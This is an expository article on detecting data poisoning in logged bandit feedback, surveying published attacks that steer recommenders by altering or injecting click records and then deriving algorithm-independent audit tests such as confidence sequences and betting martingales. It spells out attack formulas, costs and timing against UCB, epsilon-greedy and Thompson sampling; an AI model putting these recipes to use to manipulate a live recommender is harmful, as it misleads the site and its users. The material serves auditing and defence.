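# Detecting data poisoning in logged bandit feedback without knowing the learning algorithm

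## What a bandit log records and who can corrupt it

Many websites learn what to show by trial and error. A news site puts an article at the top of the page, records whether the visitor clicked, and uses that record to choose what to show the next visitor. Mathematicians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines with unknown payouts when every pull costs money. Because the system learns from its own records, someone who falsifies them can change what it shows, which researchers call data poisoning. In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Li and colleagues (2018) showed that an attacker who alters the rewards can take control of two popular bandit algorithms with an effort that grows only logarithmically. They point out that this kind of algorithm also places adverts, improves search results and allocates medical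 treatments.

An auditor, meaning anyone inside or outside the company who tests the records for corruption, often has the records but not the algorithm. What the auditor can find out depends first on what the records contain.

### Arms, rewards and regret

In the standard bandit problem there are K options, called arms, each with an average reward that is unknown in advance. In each round the learning algorithm, or learner, picks one arm, receives a reward and updates itself. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes how this works for news on Yahoo's front page. The articles are the arms, and the reward is 1 for a click and 0 for no click, so an article's average reward is its click rate. The site gets feedback only on the article it displayed, so it never finds out whether the visitor would have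 clicked on a different one.

That gap in the feedback forces the learner to explore, which means spending some visits on articles that look worse in case their early numbers were bad luck. Exploring costs clicks, and so does settling on the wrong article. Regret measures the total loss. If μ* is the average reward of the best arm, the regret after T rounds is

R(T) = T·μ* − (expected total reward of the learner).

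A learner that never improves has regret proportional to T, while the regret of standard learners on clean data grows only like log T.

Three learning rules come up again and again in this literature:

- **UCB1** (for "upper confidence bound") tries each arm once and then always picks the arm with the largest value of *average reward + 3σ√(log t / N)*, where t is the round, N is the number of times the learner has chosen that arm, and σ measures the noise in the rewards. The second term is a bonus for arms with few records, and it brings the learner back now and then to arms that look poor.
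- **Epsilon-greedy** picks an arm at random with a small probability ε, and otherwise picks the arm with the best average so far. Usually ε shrinks in proportion to 1/t, so exploration becomes rare without ever quite stopping.
- **Thompson sampling** keeps a probability distribution over each arm's click rate, based on the arm's recorded clicks and non-clicks, draws one value from each distribution and picks the arm with the highest draw. An arm with a short record has a wide distribution, so it still wins some of the draws.

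In these basic forms, all three rules depend on the past only through the number and values of each arm's recorded rewards, which makes the record worth attacking. This dependence also complicates the auditor's job, because an article with an unlucky start gets fewer displays afterwards, so the amount of data on each arm depends on the rewards recorded earlier.

The running example is a made-up news site with ten articles. The best article has a click rate of 6%, the one an attacker wants to promote has a click rate of 5%, and the other eight are somewhere below 6%. Sending 100 visits to the 5% article instead of the best one loses the site one click on average, so the difference is hard to see. After 1,000 displays each, the two articles should have about 60 and 50 clicks, but the standard deviation of the difference between the counts is also about 10. The site needs roughly 4,200 displays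 of each article before the expected gap reaches two standard deviations. UCB1 is also slow to distinguish the two articles. For click rewards σ is ½, and after 10,000 visits spread evenly over the ten articles, the bonus is still about 14 percentage points, while the gap between the two click rates is one point.

### What the rows contain

A bandit log is the time-ordered record of chosen arms and observed rewards, sometimes with more detail. Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020), in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, published a real one, about 26 million rows from ZOZOTOWN, a large Japanese fashion shop. For seven days in November 2019 the shop recommended items either by Thompson sampling or uniformly at random. Their sample rows look like this, with the user columns cut short:

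| Date | Item | Position | Click | Selection probability | User features (hashed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019-11-xx | 25 | 1 | 0 | 0.0125 | e2500f3f … |
| 2019-11-xx | 32 | 2 | 1 | 0.0871 | 7c414ef7 … |
| 2019-11-xx | 11 | 3 | 0 | 0.0613 | 60bd4df9 … |
| 2019-11-xx | 40 | 1 | 0 | 0.1889 | 7c20d9b5 … |

The selection probability is the chance that the system would show this item in this position at that moment. Statisticians call it the propensity, and ZOZO Research's *Data Release* lists the column under that name. The value in the first row, 0.0125, is 1/80, the chance of picking any one item in a random draw from the 80 in the shop's largest campaign. Clicks are much rarer here than on the imaginary news site, with click rates between 0.35% and 0.67% in the different parts of the dataset.

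Not every log keeps this much. It helps to think of four levels of detail, shown here for one invented visit to the news site:

| Level of detail | The row |
|---|---|
| Arm and reward | article 7, no click |
| Plus selection probability | article 7, no click, 0.10 |
| Plus context or ranking position | article 7, no click, 0.10, evening, phone, top slot |
| Plus account | article 7, no click, 0.10, evening, phone, top slot, account 48213 |

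With the first level alone, an auditor can study little beyond the sequence of clicks on each article. Selection probabilities let the auditor compare how often the system should have shown an article with how often it appears in the log. Contexts and positions let the auditor compare similar visits, and account identifiers are needed to look for groups of users who act together. The ZOZOTOWN log stops at the third level. Saito and colleagues hashed the user features for privacy and published no account identifiers, so an outsider cannot search the log for coordinated accounts.

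Logs can also go wrong without an attacker. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft system that stores every interaction as a context, an action, a reward and a probability. The reward often arrives by a separate data path, seconds to days after the decision, and software has to match it with the right row. On the MSN news site, editors sometimes overrode the algorithm by locking an article in place, and typical systems log only the override. A selection probability on such a row would be meaningless. Even probabilities that nobody has tampered with may be reconstructed. Saito and colleagues computed theirs by simulation, from the parameters the shop's algorithm had used. An inconsistency in a log is therefore a reason to investigate further, but does not by itself show that there was an attack.

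### Two kinds of corruption

The first kind is reward perturbation, which changes the recorded reward of a genuine interaction. The attacker subtracts some amount α from the true reward r⁰, so the learner receives r⁰ − α. The attack cost is the sum of |α| over all rounds. Jun and colleagues note that in a large system this could happen where software joins the reward to the chosen arm, or where it passes the pair to the module that updates the learner. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) explains the offline version with a news site that serves visitors all day and updates its algorithm at night, so the attacker can wait and alter the whole day's rewards at once.

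All of this requires access inside the pipeline. In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) argue that most real attackers lack this access. An outsider can't overwrite the ratings of thousands of real customers in a restaurant app, for example, but can register accounts and write false reviews. They therefore study fake-record injection, in which the attacker adds fabricated interactions and leaves the genuine ones unchanged. A fake record has to contain valid feedback (a click or no click, one to five stars), but it can concern any arm, including one the learner did not choose. The learner treats it like any other record, so it shifts the arm's average and raises the arm's count.

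Zeng and colleagues measure the size of an injection attack in two ways, by the number of fake records and by how far their rewards lie, in total, from the true averages of the arms concerned. The two can give very different figures. Suppose the best article on the news site has had 1,000 displays and 60 clicks, and the attacker wants its recorded click rate below 5%. An insider can get it down to 4.9% by erasing 11 clicks. An outsider who can only add non-clicks needs 201 of them, because 60 clicks out of 1,201 is just under 5%. Each added non-click is 0.06 below the article's average reward, so the total deviation is 201 × 0.06, or about 12, which is close to the insider's 11. Published figures for attack size are hard to interpret without knowing which measure they use.

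*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) describes a borderline case in which a bot repeatedly makes searches that trigger a competitor's advert and never clicks, so the advert seems unpopular. This counts as fake-record injection because no genuine user's record changes. But the platform did choose and display the advert, so the selection probability in the row is correct. A false record for an article that the site never displayed leaves a different trace.

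With either method, the attacker usually wants the learner to choose a target arm, which is not the best one, in nearly all rounds. The target arm should get T − o(T) of the T rounds at an attack cost of o(T), where o(T) is any quantity whose share of T shrinks towards zero as T grows. With fake records, only genuine rounds count towards success. Jun and colleagues achieve a cost of order log T, which rises by only a sixth between one million and ten million rounds. The average cost per round of a successful attack can therefore become almost invisible as the log gets longer.

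### Who is ignorant of what

"Without knowing the algorithm" can describe the attacker or the auditor, and either may know it when the other does not. For example, an attacker who used to work for the site might know exactly which rule it runs, while an outside auditor does not.

Jun and colleagues give one version of their attack for epsilon-greedy and another for UCB, so the attacker must know which algorithm the learner uses. Liu and Shroff drop that requirement. Their attacker sees each chosen arm and its genuine reward before the learner receives the reward, but knows neither the arms' true averages nor the learning rule. The attack succeeds against any learner whose regret on clean data grows like log T, so an attacker's ignorance of the rule is weak protection for the site. An attacker with only fake accounts presumably sees much less. The main attacks that Zeng and colleagues analyse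 against UCB still use the learner's running count and average for each arm, and it isn't obvious how someone with a few dozen accounts would get those.

An auditor who examines the log afterwards sees the chosen arms, the recorded rewards and whatever else the log keeps. Any genuine rewards that somebody overwrote are gone, and fake records are not marked. An outside researcher may never find out the learning rule, and an inside team may find that it has changed several times since the period in question. But the learner only chooses which article a reader sees, not whether the reader clicks. If the article's appeal and audience stay the same, its clicks should behave like draws with one fixed probability under any learning rule, and an auditor can test for that without knowing the rule.

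### Detecting corruption or tolerating it

A site could also try to make detection unnecessary by using a learner that tolerates false data. Lykouris and colleagues started this line of work. Their adversary can change the reward of any arm in any round but must do so before the learner draws its arm, and the corruption budget C is the sum of the largest change in each round. Their algorithm runs several elimination procedures in parallel at different speeds. The slower procedures tolerate more corruption, and any arm they eliminate is also removed from the faster ones. The algorithm does not need to know C. Its regret grows in proportion to C, and the paper proves that a learner with logarithmic regret on clean data cannot avoid growth of this kind. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, credit Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms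 for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, with a better bound, in which the corruption is added to the ordinary regret instead of multiplying it. They then study a stronger attacker, who sees the chosen arm before changing the reward. Against this attacker, one of their own algorithms for an unknown budget can suffer regret proportional to T from a budget of order √T. They also restate a general result that a learner with regret R on clean data can be ruined by an attack with a budget of about the same order, so a learner with lower regret can be ruined with a smaller budget. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) extends the approach to learners that present ranked lists.

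Robust learning limits the damage from an attack but doesn't detect it. A site that runs a robust algorithm may lose few clicks and never know that it was attacked, who did it, or which articles the attack favoured. Robust learning also doesn't help an outside auditor, who has last month's log but can't replace the learner. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) adds that robust algorithms have higher regret because they tolerate attacks, whereas most existing algorithms could use a detector with little effect on their regret.

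A detector is judged by its false alarm rate, which is the probability that it reports corruption in a clean log (a type I error), and its power, which is the probability that it reports corruption that is present. Power has to be stated for a specific corruption. A test that nearly always detects the erasure of half an article's clicks may nearly always miss the erasure of a sixth, and on the news site, erasing a sixth of the best article's clicks is enough to bring it level with the target. The false alarm rate has to cover all the auditor's tests together, because ten independent tests, one per article and each with a false alarm rate of 5%, will raise at least one alarm in about 40% of clean logs.

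## How an attacker steers a learner it does not know, and what that does to the log

A bandit learner's only information about its arms is the rewards it receives. If an attacker lowers the rewards of every arm except one, the learner faces a different bandit problem in which that arm is the best, and a good learner will find it. The attacker can therefore steer any good learner without knowing its algorithm.

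Jun and colleagues show this with a short calculation. Suppose the attacker knows the true averages and waits until the learner chooses an arm other than the target. The attacker then subtracts enough from the reward to put that arm's average a margin ξ below the target's. In the altered problem, each such choice adds at least ξ to the learner's regret. If the regret is at most C·log T, it follows that

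expected number of non-target choices ≤ (C/ξ)·log T.

The attacker changes rewards only in those rounds, so the total change is also of order log T. Raising the target's rewards would work too, but the learner ends up choosing the target in nearly every round, so the attacker would have to change the reward nearly every time. On the news site, raising the target's click rate from 5% to 7% takes about 20,000 false clicks per million displays.

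In a log of realistic length, the margin between the target's click rate and the others' strongly affects how often the learner shows the target. Suppose the news site runs UCB for a million visits with the exploration bonus 3σ√(log t / N) that Jun and colleagues use, where σ is ½ for clicks. The attacker erases clicks at random so that the other nine articles all record a click rate of 4%, one point below the target's. A rough calculation that equates the ten articles' UCB scores at the end of the run gives the target only about 31% of the visits. If the attacker erases every click on the other nine articles, the same calculation gives the target about 91%, but each of the nine then has about 10,000 displays and no clicks. A learner with a smaller bonus would settle on the target sooner, so the attacker could erase fewer clicks.

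### Changing genuine rewards

A real attacker has to estimate each arm's average reward from the rewards it observes. Jun and colleagues design such attackers for two learners, epsilon-greedy and UCB. After each non-target choice, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep that arm's recorded average below a cautious estimate of the target's. This is enough against epsilon-greedy, which compares only averages, although the attacker can't prevent its random exploration. The version for UCB adds a fixed extra margin to offset the exploration bonus, and a larger margin makes the learner return to non-target arms less often.

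In simulations with two arms, epsilon-greedy chose the worse arm 9,994 times in 10,000 rounds under attack and 6 times without it. Under attack, UCB chose the better arm only twice in ten million rounds. Without the attack, it chose the worse arm only 156 times. The attacker does not alter the first reward from each arm, so changing a single reward was apparently enough to steer UCB. That change has to be very large, and the paper puts no limit on its size. The cost curves for UCB have the same shape, with a jump near the beginning and slow growth afterwards.

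Liu and Shroff give up knowledge of the learner. Their attacker keeps a running average m of the genuine rewards of each arm and, whenever the learner chooses a non-target arm a, subtracts

max(0, m_a − m_target + β(N_a) + β(N_target)),

where N is the number of records on an arm. The first two terms estimate the gap between the arms, and the β terms are confidence radii that allow for error in the estimate:

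β(n) = σ·√((2/n)·log(π²Kn²/(3δ))).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every arm's genuine average stays within β of its true value in all rounds at once (a time-uniform bound). The amount subtracted therefore always exceeds the true gap, however the learner chooses arms, so the attacker doesn't need to know the learning rule. By the theorem, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the learner chooses the target in T − o(T) rounds, and the attacker subtracts a total of order log T multiplied by the sum of (gap + 4β(1)) over the other arms.

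Liu and Shroff tested the attack on epsilon-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling with two arms, 100,000 rounds, σ = 0.1 and 100 trials. Under attack, the number of times the learner chose the target arm grew in proportion to the number of rounds. The total change the attack made to the rewards grew with the gap between the arms. Because it did not know the learner, the attack changed the rewards more than Jun and colleagues' purpose-built attacks did, slightly more against epsilon-greedy and much more against UCB.

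The formula also gives the size of each change. For a true gap of 1 and δ = 0.05 in that simulation, the attacker subtracts about 1.62 on average when both arms have one record. The amount falls to about 1.16 with 10 records on the better arm and 1,000 on the target, and to about 1.06 with 100 and 10,000. The excess over the true gap shrinks as records accumulate.

This shrinking excess makes the logarithmic cost doubtful for some learners, because it plays the role of ξ in the calculation above, and the bound on non-target choices becomes useless as ξ goes to zero. The published proof carries over the logarithmic bound without addressing this. A rough calculation for UCB with the bonus 3σ√(log t / N), which Liu and Shroff also use, suggests that non-target choices grow like T^(9/16). That is still a vanishing share of the log but far more than log T, and it would fit the high cost against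 UCB in the simulation. Also, a guarantee for arms with fixed averages doesn't automatically cover rewards whose average the attacker keeps changing. If a learner checked for such changes and adjusted its behaviour, it could keep its guarantee on clean data, but the argument would not apply to it.

### The trace of a reward attack

If the true average of arm a is μ_a, the attacker subtracts about μ_a − μ_target + β(N_a) + β(N_target), so the average of the next recorded reward is about

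μ_target − β(N_a) − β(N_target).

Because the arm's own average has cancelled out, every altered arm starts well below the target and climbs towards the target's level, however good the arm really was. In a clean log, each arm would normally keep its own level. The attacker does not alter arms far worse than the target once the radii are small enough, because the formula then gives zero.

The attacker leaves the target's rewards unchanged. It changes few records overall, because the learner rarely chooses the other arms, but it changes every record on an arm that is better than the target. An auditor who looks only at that arm has no clean rewards for comparison unless the attack began late. Without them, the main clue within the arm is the climb in its rewards, and an attacker who subtracted a constant amount from the first round would remove even that.

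An attacker cannot apply the formula exactly to clicks, because a click is recorded as 0 or 1 and cannot be reduced by 1.62. With ten articles and σ = ½, β is still about 10 percentage points after 1,000 displays, which is more than any article's click rate on the news site. An attacker who followed the formula as closely as clicks allow would therefore erase every click on the rival articles for a long time.

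*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) analyses an attack of this kind on learners built for rewards that need not follow any fixed distribution. It requires only that the learner's regret over T rounds grows at most like T^α for some α between ½ and 1. The attacker has to know α, or an upper limit on it, but not the algorithm. Losses range from 0 to 1, with 1 representing the worst possible reward, such as no click. Whenever the learner chooses a non-target arm, the attacker records a loss of 1, and it leaves the target arm's losses unchanged.

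The learner observes only the loss of the arm it chose, so it sees exactly what it would see if the altered losses were real. Its regret guarantee covers losses that change from round to round, so the guarantee applies to the altered losses too. This argument avoids both difficulties with Liu and Shroff's proof. If the target's loss is always at least ρ below the maximum, every non-target choice adds at least ρ to the learner's regret. The expected number of such choices, and therefore the expected attack cost, is at most a constant times T^α/ρ.

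Ma and Zhou also prove that any attack that works without knowledge of the learner must have a cost of at least order T^α against some learner on some problem. Their example is a suitably tuned version of Exp3, a standard randomised algorithm for this setting. This lower bound matches the cost above, except when the target itself sometimes has the maximum loss. The attacker then has to improve the target's record as well, and the best cost Ma and Zhou achieve is of order T^((1+α)/2). For α = ½ and a million rounds, the two rates are about 1,000 and 32,000, ignoring constants.

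Their simulations with two arms and a million rounds include both cases:

| Target's genuine loss | Target choices by Exp3 without attack | With attack | Attack cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 0.5 | 1.5% | 98.5% | about 14,500 |
| always 1 (the worst possible) | 0.81% | 92.4% | about 114,000 |

In the first case, every record of the rival arm shows the worst value, which would be obvious in a click log. In the second, the attacker also changes nearly every record of the target, though the size of the change falls to about 0.03 by the millionth round. The rule that an attack changes few records and none of the target's fails when no reward can be lower than the target's.

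An attacker who alters a stored batch before an update leaves a different pattern. Liu and Shroff look for the changes with the smallest sum of squares that would make a known learning rule rank the target first. If the rule depends on the averages, the smallest such change shifts all of an arm's rewards in the batch by the same amount. It raises the target's rewards a little and lowers those of its rivals. The break then falls between one batch and the next, with no climb inside the batch. In 1,000 trials with five arms and 1,000 rounds, every attack succeeded. The changes, measured by the square root of their summed squares, came to less than 10% of the original rewards for epsilon-greedy, 5% for Thompson sampling and 2% for UCB.

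Liu and Shroff concluded that no good learner is immune to their online attack. Wang and colleagues later qualified this by showing that a learner that knows the attacker's budget C in advance can keep its regret to order (K/Δ)·log T + K·C, where Δ is the gap between the two best arms. A budget of order log T therefore does not ruin such a learner, but sites rarely know an attacker's budget. Liu and Shroff's argument also assumes that the attacker can lower each arm's reward separately. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) studies multi-step decisions whose rewards depend on shared features, and proves that for some targets, no attack with a budget of o(T) can make a certain standard learner choose them nearly always.

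### Adding false records

An attacker who injects fake records must outweigh an arm's genuine feedback. Zeng and colleagues show how to do this to UCB. Their attacker waits until a non-target arm has log T/δ₀² records, where δ₀ is a setting the attacker chooses, and then adds records with the lowest valid reward until the arm's average falls below a cautious estimate of the target's. The fake records lower the arm's average. They also raise its count, which shrinks the bonus that would lead UCB to choose it again. With high probability, the learner does not choose the arm again until at least round exp(N·δ₀²), where N is the arm's number of records.

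A test of this attack used ten films from the MovieLens ratings as the arms, with the least popular film as the target. Each simulated rating was either positive or not. Over a million rounds and 20 runs, UCB chose the target 99.68% of the time. With δ₀ = 0.2, the attacker waits until each of the other nine films has 346 genuine ratings, or about 3,100 in all, which accounts for nearly all of the 0.32% of rounds in which UCB chose another film. After the attacker first injected false ratings for a film, UCB never chose it again. A version of the attack that added at most ten false ratings at a time did equally well.

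The log would therefore contain a burst of the worst possible ratings on each rival film, or a series of small bursts, after which the film rarely appears. The attacker can mix in better false ratings as long as the batch's average is low enough, but then needs more false ratings in total. The genuine ratings from before the burst stay in the log, so there is still something to compare the false ratings with, unlike when someone has altered every reward for an arm.

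Zeng and colleagues then added the same false ratings, in the same numbers for each film, at random times. The learner chose the target in 0.02% of rounds, or about 200 in a million. Presumably most of the false ratings came too late, when the learner already had many genuine ratings for the film it chose most often and a few bad ones hardly moved the average. An attacker who can't see the learner's choices would therefore find it hard to copy the successful timing.

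Such an attacker can still do harm. Random timing is a crude strategy, and an outsider can often do better by guessing when an article or product is new and has little feedback. Xu, Kumar and Abernethy designed an attack in 2021 that never observes the learner's choices and acts only in periods fixed in advance. An auditor therefore has reason to look hardest at the early records of each arm, where a few false ones have the most influence.

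The 99.68% also depends on how far the target's average reward is above the lowest possible reward. False records can't push an arm's average below zero clicks, and the attack on UCB requires each rival's average to be at least 3σδ₀ below the target's. The news site's target has a click rate of 5%, so δ₀ must be below 1/30. The site would then have to display each rival article more than 12,000 times before the first false record, and the target could get at most about 89% of a million visits.

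### When the attacker has to praise the target

In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026) study the fewest records an attacker must add to a learner's log to succeed once that room runs out. The learner starts from a stored log of past interactions (a warm start), and the attacker can add valid records to it only before the learner goes live.

The attacker has two ways to spend them. Good records on the target raise its average by some amount ρ, but up to T genuine records will later dilute them, so this takes about Tρ/R false records, where R is the width of the reward range. Bad records on the rivals shrink their UCB bonuses, and each rival needs about 9σ²·log T/ρ² records for its bonus to fall below ρ. The total is

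Tρ/R + 9σ²·(K−1)·log T/ρ².

A larger ρ increases the first term and decreases the second. At the minimum, the first term is exactly twice the second, so two thirds of the false records raise the target's average. The paper proves that if the target's true average is close enough to the lower limit, any attack that makes UCB choose the target nearly always, at close to the minimum cost, must divide its false records in roughly this proportion. When the true average is well above that limit, the attacker hardly needs to raise it, and the cost falls to order K·log T.

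Near the limit, the attack needs many false entries. For ten arms, a million rounds and σ = ½, the formula gives about 82,000 false successes on the target and 41,000 false failures on the rivals, together about 12% of the record. In an experiment with MovieLens ratings, the attack made UCB choose the target film, *Glitter*, in every round after UCB went live, although only 11 of the film's 669 ratings were positive. When an attack only suppressed the other films, UCB still chose them nearly half the time over a million rounds.

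The result brings the theory closer to ordinary cheating, in which sellers pay for five-star reviews of their own products. It also means we can no longer assume that the target's rewards are genuine. The target would start the log with a long run of successes, then drop sharply to its true level once real users respond. However, Zeng, Poon and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the learner's policy, the final round and the entire clean log. They also construct attacks for Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy, but the two-to-one split is specific to UCB because it comes from the way UCB's bonus shrinks.

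The table below lists the traces left by an attacker who makes no special effort to hide. A test needs enough data to detect them, and an attacker who knows the test can design the attack to evade it, as Wang and colleagues do in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*. Other attacks target systems that use contexts or rank several items.

| Attack | What the attacker needs to know | Records touched | Expected trace |
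|---|---|---|---|
| Jun and colleagues, altered rewards | Which algorithm runs; every choice and genuine reward | Non-target arms only; against UCB, sometimes a single record | A very large drop early on, then small changes |
| Liu and Shroff, altered rewards, live | Every choice and genuine reward; the noise level; not the algorithm | Every reward on arms better than the target | Rewards climb towards the target's level, and the altered arms come to look alike |
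| Liu and Shroff, altered batch | The algorithm and the stored rewards | Potentially all records in the batch, including the target's | A level shift between batches, none within a batch |
| Ma and Zhou, altered rewards | Every choice and genuine reward; the rate at which regret grows | All non-target rewards; the target's too if they are near the worst value | Non-target arms with no successes at all; sometimes a small, fading improvement in the target |
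| Zeng and colleagues, added records | For the UCB attack, the algorithm and its current counts and averages | False records on non-target arms; genuine ones unchanged | Bursts of bad feedback, after which the arm nearly disappears |
| Zeng, Poon and colleagues, records added before launch | The policy, the final round and the clean log | Near the lower reward limit, two thirds of the false records on the target | A run of successes on the target, then a drop to its true level; early failures on the rivals |

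## Tests that stay valid whatever algorithm chose the arms

Most of the traces in the table above concern the order of an arm's rewards. The obvious way to look for them is to test whether chance could explain the order of each article's clicks. Textbook tests for this usually assume that the number of records for each article was fixed in advance, but in a bandit log that number depends on the clicks themselves.

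### How the learner's choices distort an arm's record

Suppose a learner permanently drops an arm after its first failure. The logged rewards of every dropped arm are then all successes except the last. An auditor who suspects late tampering might apply a permutation test, which compares the actual order of the rewards with all their possible orders. If the failure were equally likely to be in any of the n positions, it would be last with probability 1/n. At a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, the auditor would therefore report corruption whenever a dropped arm has 20 or more logged rewards. An arm with a success rate of 90% reaches 20 logged rewards if its first 19 are all successes, so the real false alarm rate is 0.9^19, or about 13.5%. For an arm with a success rate of 99%, it is about 83%.

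The error is treating all the orders as equally likely. Under this learner only one order was possible, because an earlier failure would have ended the record. *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data* (Nair and Janson, 2023) gives a general framework for valid tests of this type. But to correct the permutation test here, the auditor would have to know how likely the learner was to produce each order, which depends on the learning rule.

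Averages are also unreliable. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, derive the exact bias for an arm that the experimenter stops sampling at its first success. Swapping success and failure in their formula gives the bias for the dropped arm. If that arm's true success rate is 90%, its recorded success rate averages only about 74%.

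Ordinary learners have a milder version of the same problem. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that after any fixed number of rounds, every arm's recorded average is, in expectation, at or below its true average. They assume that better rewards from an arm never make the learner less likely to choose it, and that when the learner chooses a different arm, the first arm's rewards don't affect which one. Epsilon-greedy, Thompson sampling and a version of UCB all meet these conditions. The bias arises because the learner chooses an arm more often after a lucky start, which brings the arm's average back down, but less often after an unlucky start, so the low average remains.

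Their smallest example has two arms and three rounds. The learner tries each arm once, then picks the one with the better reward, and chooses arm 1 in a tie. The bias of arm 2 is

−½·μ₂·(1 − μ₂)·(1 − μ₁).

If arm 1 is the news site's best article, with a true click rate of 6%, and arm 2 is the attacker's target, with a true click rate of 5%, the target's expected recorded click rate is about 2.8%. This bias is much smaller in a long log, but it can persist for arms that the learner rarely chooses.

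Shin and colleagues give a general formula in which the bias of an arm's average is

−Cov(recorded average, number of records) / (expected number of records).

They also show that the bias can be upward. If someone picks the arm with the highest average after the data are in, that average tends to be too high. An auditor who compares the log with click rates from a separate experiment could therefore find fewer clicks than expected on most articles and more on the most successful one, which looks very much like an attack.

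Shin and colleagues prove that an arm's expected total reward equals its true average times its expected number of records. The clicks themselves are therefore not distorted, and the bias appears only when the auditor divides by a number of records that depends on the rewards.

### The reward stack

This suggests separating the rewards from the learner's decisions about how many of them to collect. We can imagine that before the site goes live, someone writes down an endless list of rewards for each article, all drawn independently with that article's click rate. Each time the learner chooses an article, it receives the next reward on that article's list, without seeing the ones that follow. Shin and colleagues point out that this produces logs with exactly the same probabilities as drawing a fresh reward each time.

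In this picture, the learner controls only how many cards it turns over in each stack, not their order or values. An article's record is always the first N cards of its stack, where N may depend on everything the learner has observed, including the rewards of other articles.

Suppose an auditor has a statement about the first n cards, such as "their average is within r(n) of the true click rate", and can show that with probability at least 95% it holds for every n at once. If it holds for every n, it also holds for whatever N the learner arrived at. The chance of a violation in the log is therefore at most 5% for any learner, so the auditor doesn't need to know whether the arms were chosen by UCB, Thompson sampling, a learner that drops an arm at its first failure, or a rule that the site's engineers changed every week.

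A bound that holds with 95% probability only at each fixed n gives no such protection. An auditor who computes an ordinary 95% interval after every record will eventually get one that misses the true average, and a learner can happen to stop at that point.

The argument requires the learner to choose each arm before its reward is revealed. If the site could identify in advance which visitors would click and showed the article only to them, the log would contain selected cards from the stack instead of the first N.

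### A bound for all sample sizes

A time-uniform bound takes only a few lines to derive. For independent rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of an average at one fixed sample size n:

P(|average of the first n − true average| ≥ r) ≤ 2·exp(−2nr²).

The auditor wants a total false alarm rate of α over K arms and all values of n. The probability that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so the auditor can divide α among them. Let each arm have an allowance of 6α/(π²Kn²) for sample size n. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the allowances add up to α/K for each arm and α in total. Setting the right-hand side of Hoeffding's inequality equal to the allowance and solving for r gives

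r(n) = √( log(π²Kn²/(3α)) / (2n) ).

This is the confidence radius β(n) from Liu and Shroff's attack, with σ = ½ and δ = α. The attacker and the auditor have the same problem, since neither knows how many rewards the learner will collect from each arm.

For ten articles and α = 5%, the radius is about 10 percentage points after 1,000 displays and 1.2 points after 100,000. For a single article and a sample size fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives 4.3 points after 1,000 displays. The radius is so large partly because the union bound treats errors at neighbouring sample sizes as separate events, although the averages of the first 1,000 and the first 1,001 rewards are nearly the same.

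Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, derive narrower bounds. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value at once with a stated probability. Scaled to rewards between 0 and 1, the simplest of theirs has a radius of

0.85·√( (log log(2n) + 0.72·log(10.4/α)) / n ).

With α = 0.5% for each of the ten articles, this comes to about 7.4 percentage points after 1,000 displays and 0.8 after 100,000. Another of their bounds adapts to the actual variance of the rewards. This helps a great deal with clicks, because at a click rate of 5% the standard deviation is about 0.22, less than half the worst case of 0.5 that the simple formulas assume. With careful tuning, their intervals are less than twice as wide as ordinary ones across five orders of magnitude in sample size.

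Howard and colleagues also prove that the guarantee covers any random time, including one chosen with hindsight. An auditor can therefore search the whole log for the most suspicious moment without raising the false alarm rate.

*Confidence Horizons* (2026) reviews another type of confidence sequence that, like most ordinary intervals, relies on the central limit theorem. These sequences have only approximate guarantees for short records, and a good learner leaves comparatively short records for most arms.

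An auditor can use confidence sequences without knowing an arm's click rate, by checking whether the intervals at different points in the arm's record have any value in common.

### Betting against a clean log

Another kind of time-uniform test has the auditor place imaginary bets against the claim that the log is clean. Suppose an earlier experiment put an article's click rate at 6%, and the auditor suspects that someone has been erasing half its clicks. The auditor starts with one unit of money and multiplies it after each display by

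- 0.03/0.06 = 0.5 if the log shows a click,
- 0.97/0.94 ≈ 1.032 if it shows none.

If the log is clean, the bet is fair, because 0.06 × 0.5 + 0.94 × (0.97/0.94) = 1. The auditor's expected wealth after the next display therefore equals their current wealth. Statisticians call a non-negative process with this property, starting at 1, a test martingale. Its value when the record ends is an e-value, a non-negative evidence score whose expected value is at most one when the log is clean. This bound holds even though the learner decides when the record ends, because a stopping rule that doesn't use information about future outcomes can't make a fair game profitable on average.

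The auditor can raise an alarm if the wealth ever reaches 1/α. By Ville's inequality, the probability of this happening in a clean log is at most α. To see why, take α = 5% and suppose the auditor stops betting as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If this happens with probability P, the expected final wealth is at least 20·P. It is also at most 1 because the game is fair, so P is at most 5%.

If the first 100 displays get 3 clicks, the auditor's wealth is about 2.6 units. If 310 displays get 9 clicks, the wealth is about 25 units, and the auditor can report corruption at a false alarm rate of 5%. If someone is erasing half the clicks, the wealth typically takes about 310 displays to reach 20 units.

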